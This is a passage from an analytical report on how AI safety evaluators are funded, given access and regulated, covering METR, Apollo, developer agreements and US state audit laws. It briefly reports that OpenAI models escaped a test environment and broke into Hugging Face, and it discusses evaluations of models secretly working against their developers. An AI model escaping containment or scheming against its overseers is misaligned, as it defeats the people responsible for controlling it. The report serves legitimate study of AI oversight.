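Corporate bonds and CDOs make the most useful comparison, because the same agencies rated both and charged issuers for both. Outsiders can judge a corporate bond from the company's public accounts, and the agencies can rate it even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn point out that the arranger of a complex security can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. CDO ratings were much more biased, which suggests that evaluators are more accurate when others can see the evidence and judge for themselves.

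Having a true value to compare a result against helps only if somebody makes the comparison. False passes were widespread in both vehicle inspections and factory audits, even though a government inspector could retest a car in minutes and a second laboratory could measure a factory's dust. By contrast, S&P's ratings improved when Egan-Jones began publishing a second opinion.

Evaluators were less biased where there were fewer of them in Chile, and perhaps in the corporate bond market, but the same three agencies dominated the CDO market, where ratings failed worst. Legal liability may explain why consulting fees did not seem to affect auditors' going-concern opinions, though none of these studies isolates the effect of liability.

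Fast exposure does not guarantee accuracy either, since errors in CDO ratings came to light sooner than many errors in corporate bond ratings. But it may affect whether competition helps. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose accuracy seems to improve with competition. Analysts make short-term predictions that investors can soon check, and the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly.

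## How are AI safety evaluators paid, chosen and given access?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier developers, run most safety tests themselves. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report that lists tests and their results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, so outsiders carried out at most about 166. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some of them get money from developers they help to evaluate.

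The paper also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding, a greater concentration than chance would produce. The map is incomplete because developers decide which evaluations to cite, and the funding data cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Contracts can limit that disclosure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators, which treat their own terms as confidential.

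*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a market with only a few specialised private evaluators and government agencies, in which only a few developers take part, all voluntarily. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an outside evaluation usually happens because a developer gives an evaluator access or commissions and pays one.

### Fees, donations and taxes

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donation-funded nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether they behave dangerously. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their employees. It took no fee from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. But OpenAI, Anthropic,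 Google DeepMind and Meta let it use their models for free, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* (2026).

Donations can be unreliable. The revenue of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter. Redwood kept working by spending its savings.

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, either as direct payment or as credit for using its models. It says that some decline, but doesn't name them. It also says that payment never depends on the results, although OpenAI still decides whom to hire next time.

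Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who build and use them. Its *Scheming research* page lists assessments of Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Working with several developers makes Apollo less dependent on any one of them, but it also makes Apollo a common agent (one agent serving several clients), and those clients could share the cost of leniency.

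Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, raised $40 million from investors in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inner workings of models.

The largest commercial arrangement is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. At $1 billion, Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about 15 times what METR received in 2024. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

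Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on evaluators working inside AI companies. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that such evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture appears not to meet that condition.

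A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic. But its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, and the contract could matter much more to Faculty than to Accenture, just as Enron's business mattered much more to Arthur Andersen's Houston partners than to the whole firm.

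Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs fees from developers. But they have relied on developers for early access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes (the American one under an earlier name) and with private evaluators on tests of its o3 model. It gave its outside evaluators early versions of the model and the final release candidates.

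### Payment without a fee

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still have other benefits to lose. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR.

Computing credit costs a developer less to provide than an outsider would pay for the same computing. If a test uses computing that would cost an outsider $500,000 but costs the developer $100,000 to provide, the developer can give the evaluator something worth five times what it spends. In the menu auction, this kind of payment gives a payer extra influence.

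Access to unreleased models may be worth more than the credit. Without it, an evaluator can test only models that are already public, so its findings come later and are less useful, and donors and skilled staff may lose interest. But access rewards leniency only if a critical report would put it at risk. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. However, Anthropic has publicly promised METR access, so withdrawing it after a harsh report would attract attention. A less visible penalty, such as a shorter testing period or a narrower question next time, seems more likely.

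Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can also give evaluators publicity by featuring their findings in system cards. He adds that developers have used somewhat frightening results about their models' abilities to their own advantage. So a developer does not always want the most reassuring finding, because a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

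Future jobs are another possible reward. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people with the skills to audit AI companies often get lucrative offers from those companies. A buyout could be a larger reward. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, though they could still sell later.

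METR disclosed, in a passage that SE Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such friendships could produce the kind of unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors. A ban on payments that depend on findings would not affect free computing, publicity, job offers or friendships.

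### Donors who own shares in developers

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers may still take money from people who own part of one. Most of the argument about this concerns METR and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company.

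In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that these shares help to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said his organisation did not receive the shares. METR's named funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement Moskovitz is associated with.

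Critics care because the sums are large. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. A report that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the owner of that stake $77 million, slightly more than all the commitments METR announced in August. However, the foundation would bear that loss. METR would suffer only if a donor cut its grants in response, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

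Coefficient Giving co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism to prevent this. The newsletter describes a similar link at SaferAI, which grades companies on their safety practices. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times.

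### Working inside the developers

Until recently, most outside evaluators had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Developers gave them a model to test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

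Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier study narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which gives evaluators much more access than the second and similar publication rights.

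On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements with two of Anthropic's arrangements. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
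|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | More limited information | Only what Anthropic approves |
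| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Relevant code, training data and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
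| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Internal models and systems | General lessons, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators at OpenAI also have limited time and scope. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

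Evaluators' access to employees is also disputed. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Those messages could reveal problems that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

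The restrictions came weeks after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were actually fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, the firings may make employees more cautious with evaluators.

OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It let the evaluators in voluntarily. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but says they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

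In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to and had reduced the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither man publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

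### Who decides what the public reads?

Developers have legitimate reasons to check reports before publication. Details of a model's training are valuable to competitors, and some findings could help criminals. But readers may need the same details to judge the risk.

OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything based on their work. The best-documented use of this power was minor. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. But an evaluator might leave out what it expects the developer to reject, so a veto could influence a report even if it is never used.

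In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

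Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible. Its agreement with METR does not let it veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is stricter than Anthropic's with METR but looser than the summer pilot. OpenAI can withhold information and redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's reasons, so Apollo's right to explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions is important.

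Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, but Apollo finds no other proof and OpenAI will not confirm this, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

### A voluntary standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, issued a standard in 2025, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The conditions cover access, payments that depend on findings, and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest. Evaluators that adopt the standard also answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

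AEF-1 does not bind developers. It says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, only five before the release of its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and got four, as its AEF-1 disclosure shows. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If an evaluator refused such terms, the developer could release the model without its tests or find another evaluator that accepts the terms.

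## What do AI audit laws and voluntary accords require of evaluators?

Until recently, AI developers could refuse any outside evaluation. In 2026 several American states passed laws on AI audits, and members of Congress proposed a national law. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Most of these rules let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. The rules differ more in who reads the report and in what a lenient evaluator could lose.

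### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois has the first American law that requires large AI developers to buy an outside audit. The bill, SB 315, passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Starting in 2028, the law requires yearly audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

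The developer hires and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that no payment may depend on the result. The effect of the first restriction will depend largely on whether "financial interest" covers other business between the two, such as Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, but no public body licenses auditors.

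Under a ban on payments that depend on an audit's result, a developer can still reward an auditor for a favorable result by rehiring it, because the developer can choose a different auditor each year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. A developer could also use the trial to learn how strict an auditor is before having to publish anything.

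The audit's scope is fairly narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an honest auditor could report full compliance with a weak framework. But it is easier to establish whether a company ran a test it had promised than whether its model is safe, so a second auditor would have a better chance of exposing a false finding.

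Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. To protect its secrets, the developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits leave less evidence for anyone who later checks the auditor's work.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose instead that the body overseeing licensed evaluators receive the full report and the public receive a structured statement of the result and its limits.

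The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as not having an audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to the developer, not to an auditor that overlooks a problem. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. Illinois will also charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, but it will not use that money to pay auditors.

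### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California passed two laws in September 2026. The governor approved one of them, SB 813, on September 9, and it is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues also list it as enacted, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in August, says that the bill failed.

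The Institute's essay describes a much older version of the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a version that presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let an injured person try to rebut this. The final law includes neither the immunity nor the presumption. It provides only that an audit done to an approved standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it.

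SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. Developers do not have to hire one. An IVO may charge the party it assesses "reasonable market rates" as long as the payment does not depend on the result, and that party must not control it.

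The agency must also write IVO suspension procedures that take into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to hand over its findings.

The agency must consult working groups on standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The menu-auction model gives a reason to watch these groups closely, because companies gain most from a lenient standard when it covers them all and they can coordinate. The safety experts could speak for the public, which makes no offers in the model, but the law doesn't specify how many experts the groups must include.

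The second law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits whether the controls on an AI system satisfy state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions:

- Auditors may not assess their own work, or have a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
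- An audit firm may not assign people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, they can accept one as soon as their part in the audit ends, so the hope of a job could influence their report.

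AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Unless another law requires publication, a developer could order several audits and show outsiders only the most favorable one. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's access, which would help anyone relying on the audit who could obtain the report.

A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to fix the problem, which would end all its work of this kind in California. The agency can also refer it to the attorney general. The law is weakest at detecting misconduct. The state can investigate when someone reports it, but the law creates no back-checks, and people who have never seen a report are unlikely to notice that it was too generous. An auditor's own employees are better placed to complain, and the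 law protects them from retaliation. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Losing IVO status under SB 813 is a milder threat. An auditor could go on auditing without it, provided that it stayed registered.

### Connecticut's certificates

Connecticut's law, enacted in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Participation is voluntary for companies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers would typically select and pay their IVO. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

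In Connecticut, a verified company can use the result as evidence in its favour in a civil case, but it does not get full immunity. This gives companies a reason to buy verification even if their customers ignore it, much as bond issuers bought ratings for the regulatory benefits. An IVO may be tempted to skimp on its checks, though less than it would be if verification gave full immunity, because a court can examine how carefully it did its work.

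Capping the number of IVOs at five may also help. A developer that dislikes a strict one has at most four others to try, and each IVO has more business to lose than it would in a crowded market. In Chile, inspection firms became more lenient when the government let in competitors.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The July version would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their risk controls are good enough.

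A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs, receive their reports and require them to disclose their funding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says an IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. A developer that broke the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

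The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate risk controls. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would protect IVOs that report problems, but it might also encourage them to pad their reports with minor warnings to cover anything that later went wrong.

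Unless a disaster happened, it would often be hard to prove that an IVO had been too lenient. The bill defines adequate controls as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and whether they do is largely a matter of judgment.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The threat of lawsuits may help keep company auditors honest about clients close to failure, and the draft would have removed that deterrent for IVOs.

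The FRONTIER Act is not yet law and has already been revised. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on frontier AI audits, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of its targets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws or set binding federal safety standards.

### Voluntary commitments in Europe and at the White House

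The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose the most serious risks commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. The developer appoints the evaluators. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none.

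The developer sends the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office as part of its own report on the model. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, but the code contains no penalty for a lax evaluator. Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the model after release. They agree not to take legal action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings in good faith, which makes it safer for them to be strict.

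The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also lets developers hire their own auditors. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

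The table gives the probable effect of each instrument on an evaluator's incentives.

| Instrument | Cost of a lenient report to the evaluator | Client's freedom to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Slightly higher, because the public can read a redacted report | Unchanged |
| California AB 1405 | Higher, if somebody reports the auditor | Limited to registered auditors |
| California SB 813 | Slightly higher, if clients value IVO status | Unchanged |
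| Connecticut's pilot | Higher, if the state withdraws approval from lax IVOs | Limited to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Much higher for IVOs, if failures come to light | Limited to licensed IVOs |
| EU code of practice | Little change | Unchanged |
| White House accord | Little change | Unchanged |

### The case for licensed verifiers

IVOs draw heavily on the idea of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. In such a market, the government sets the outcomes AI developers must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which answer to the government for the results.

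Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, promotes a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets standards, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a developer and keep it as a client, while Fathom's verifiers could only refuse to certify it, and might lose its fees by doing so.

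Supporters of both versions argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers could hire people with the right skills, update their tests quickly and compete to improve them. A verifier that let its standards slip could lose its licence.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues against simply funding a government agency to run the tests, because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet and researchers cannot say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market, she argues, would attract money and talent to testing. Unlike Fathom's opt-in model, her proposal would make verification mandatory for catastrophic risks.

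### Is the threat of losing a licence enough?

The Institute for Law & AI objects that independent verification organizations (IVOs) chosen and paid by developers have a financial reason to be lenient, and would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. Scholl compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had official status but still competed for business from the arrangers of the securities they rated. He expects IVOs to apply the minimum rules the government allows and to compete on speed and cost. Some customers might prefer a lightly checked AI system, since other people would bear much of the harm if it failed.

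He also doubts that governments would punish a lax evaluator severely. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Qualified AI evaluators are also scarce, so a regulator might hesitate to revoke an evaluator's licence.

The threat of losing a licence deters leniency more when the evaluator has more business to lose. Suppose a favourable report is worth 8 through renewal, as in the earlier laboratory example. If losing its licence would cost an evaluator 100 in future profits, an 8% chance of losing it would cancel the reward. For an evaluator with a single client and only 20 to lose, the chance would have to be 40%. Few developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, so some evaluators may be close to the single-client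 case.

One answer to these objections is to supervise the evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN accepts that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play" business, and says accreditors must check that everyone follows the same rules. Fathom concedes that AI assurance does not yet have an equivalent of the detailed independence rules for financial auditors.

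Accreditation alone may not keep evaluators honest. In Gujarat, many auditors filed false readings even though the pollution board could revoke their accreditation. Licensing also does nothing about friendships and shared beliefs between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified AI evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors.

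Hadfield's proposal offers a different safeguard. The government, not the verifier, decides how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that changed verifiers would still face the same limit. This works well when measurement is easy, as with dust from a chimney. When nobody knows how much testing is enough, a verifier can be lenient by testing less, without changing the official limit.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. Some competition is still possible under random assignment, as in Gujarat, where assigned auditors competed for accuracy bonuses instead of clients. Doing the same for AI would require a reliable second measurement to check each verdict against, which doesn't yet exist for many of the risks that worry Hadfield.

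## Do AI evaluators favour the developers that pay them?

If the models of auditors and rating agencies also apply to AI evaluators, developers' power to choose evaluators, pay them and give them access should have effects that outsiders can look for. The table lists four of these effects.

| Prediction | Reasoning | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluators report more favourably | A good report raises the chance of another contract | Paid evaluators are usually milder than unpaid ones about the same system |
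| Developers drift to lenient evaluators | A strict laboratory loses clients to a lenient one | Developers replace evaluators after bad reports |
| Critics lose access | Access is worth money, and a developer can withdraw it | Access shrinks after critical reports but not after mild ones |
| Tests narrow to what developers accept | An evaluator that refuses a developer's terms has nothing to test | Evaluators propose broad assessments and carry out narrow ones |

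### How large a bias could anyone detect?

The cleanest test of whether fees affect findings would give two evaluators the same model, access and deadline, and have the developer pay only one of them. A small bias would be hard to detect this way. In the supplier audits described earlier, inspectors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid and 6.5 otherwise. If AI evaluators found problems at those rates, and the counts varied as independent chance events do, researchers would need about 270 pairs of evaluations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the study that mapped evaluators and their funders covered only 75 system cards.

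In Gujarat, auditors reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the dust limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. A bias that large would be much easier to find, and about a dozen evaluations of each kind would usually reveal it.

Much of the public evidence about AI evaluators concerns METR, which doesn't charge developers. Its record can show whether access leads to favourable reports, but it provides little evidence about the effect of fees.

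### METR's two reports on Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the report's claim that, as of July, misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it.

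Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions.

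On November 5 METR published a second, much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The uncertainty range for the speed-up was wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

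The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold and that the company's report had understated the acceleration.

According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Anthropic did not pay for this work but gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and let it interview employees.

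Both reports are evidence against the idea that access alone secures a favourable finding. But METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was low, and that agreement may matter more to the company than criticism of its methods. Rapid progress is also not clearly bad news for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative in the November assessment. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers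 go faster.

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. But it acknowledges in its redaction summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. A developer can therefore use redactions to prevent anyone else from checking an evaluator's conclusions, even without restricting the conclusions themselves.

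Smaller redactions are also hard to assess from outside. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the changes had affected neither METR's conclusions nor its tone. Readers can check the conclusions against the published evidence, but they would need the earlier draft to judge whether the tone had changed.

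METR has sometimes made such comparisons possible. When Anthropic planned to revise a report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model in March 2026, METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised text, with an appendix on the differences. METR did much the same in May with its review of another Anthropic report.

### Testing 27 models and showing one

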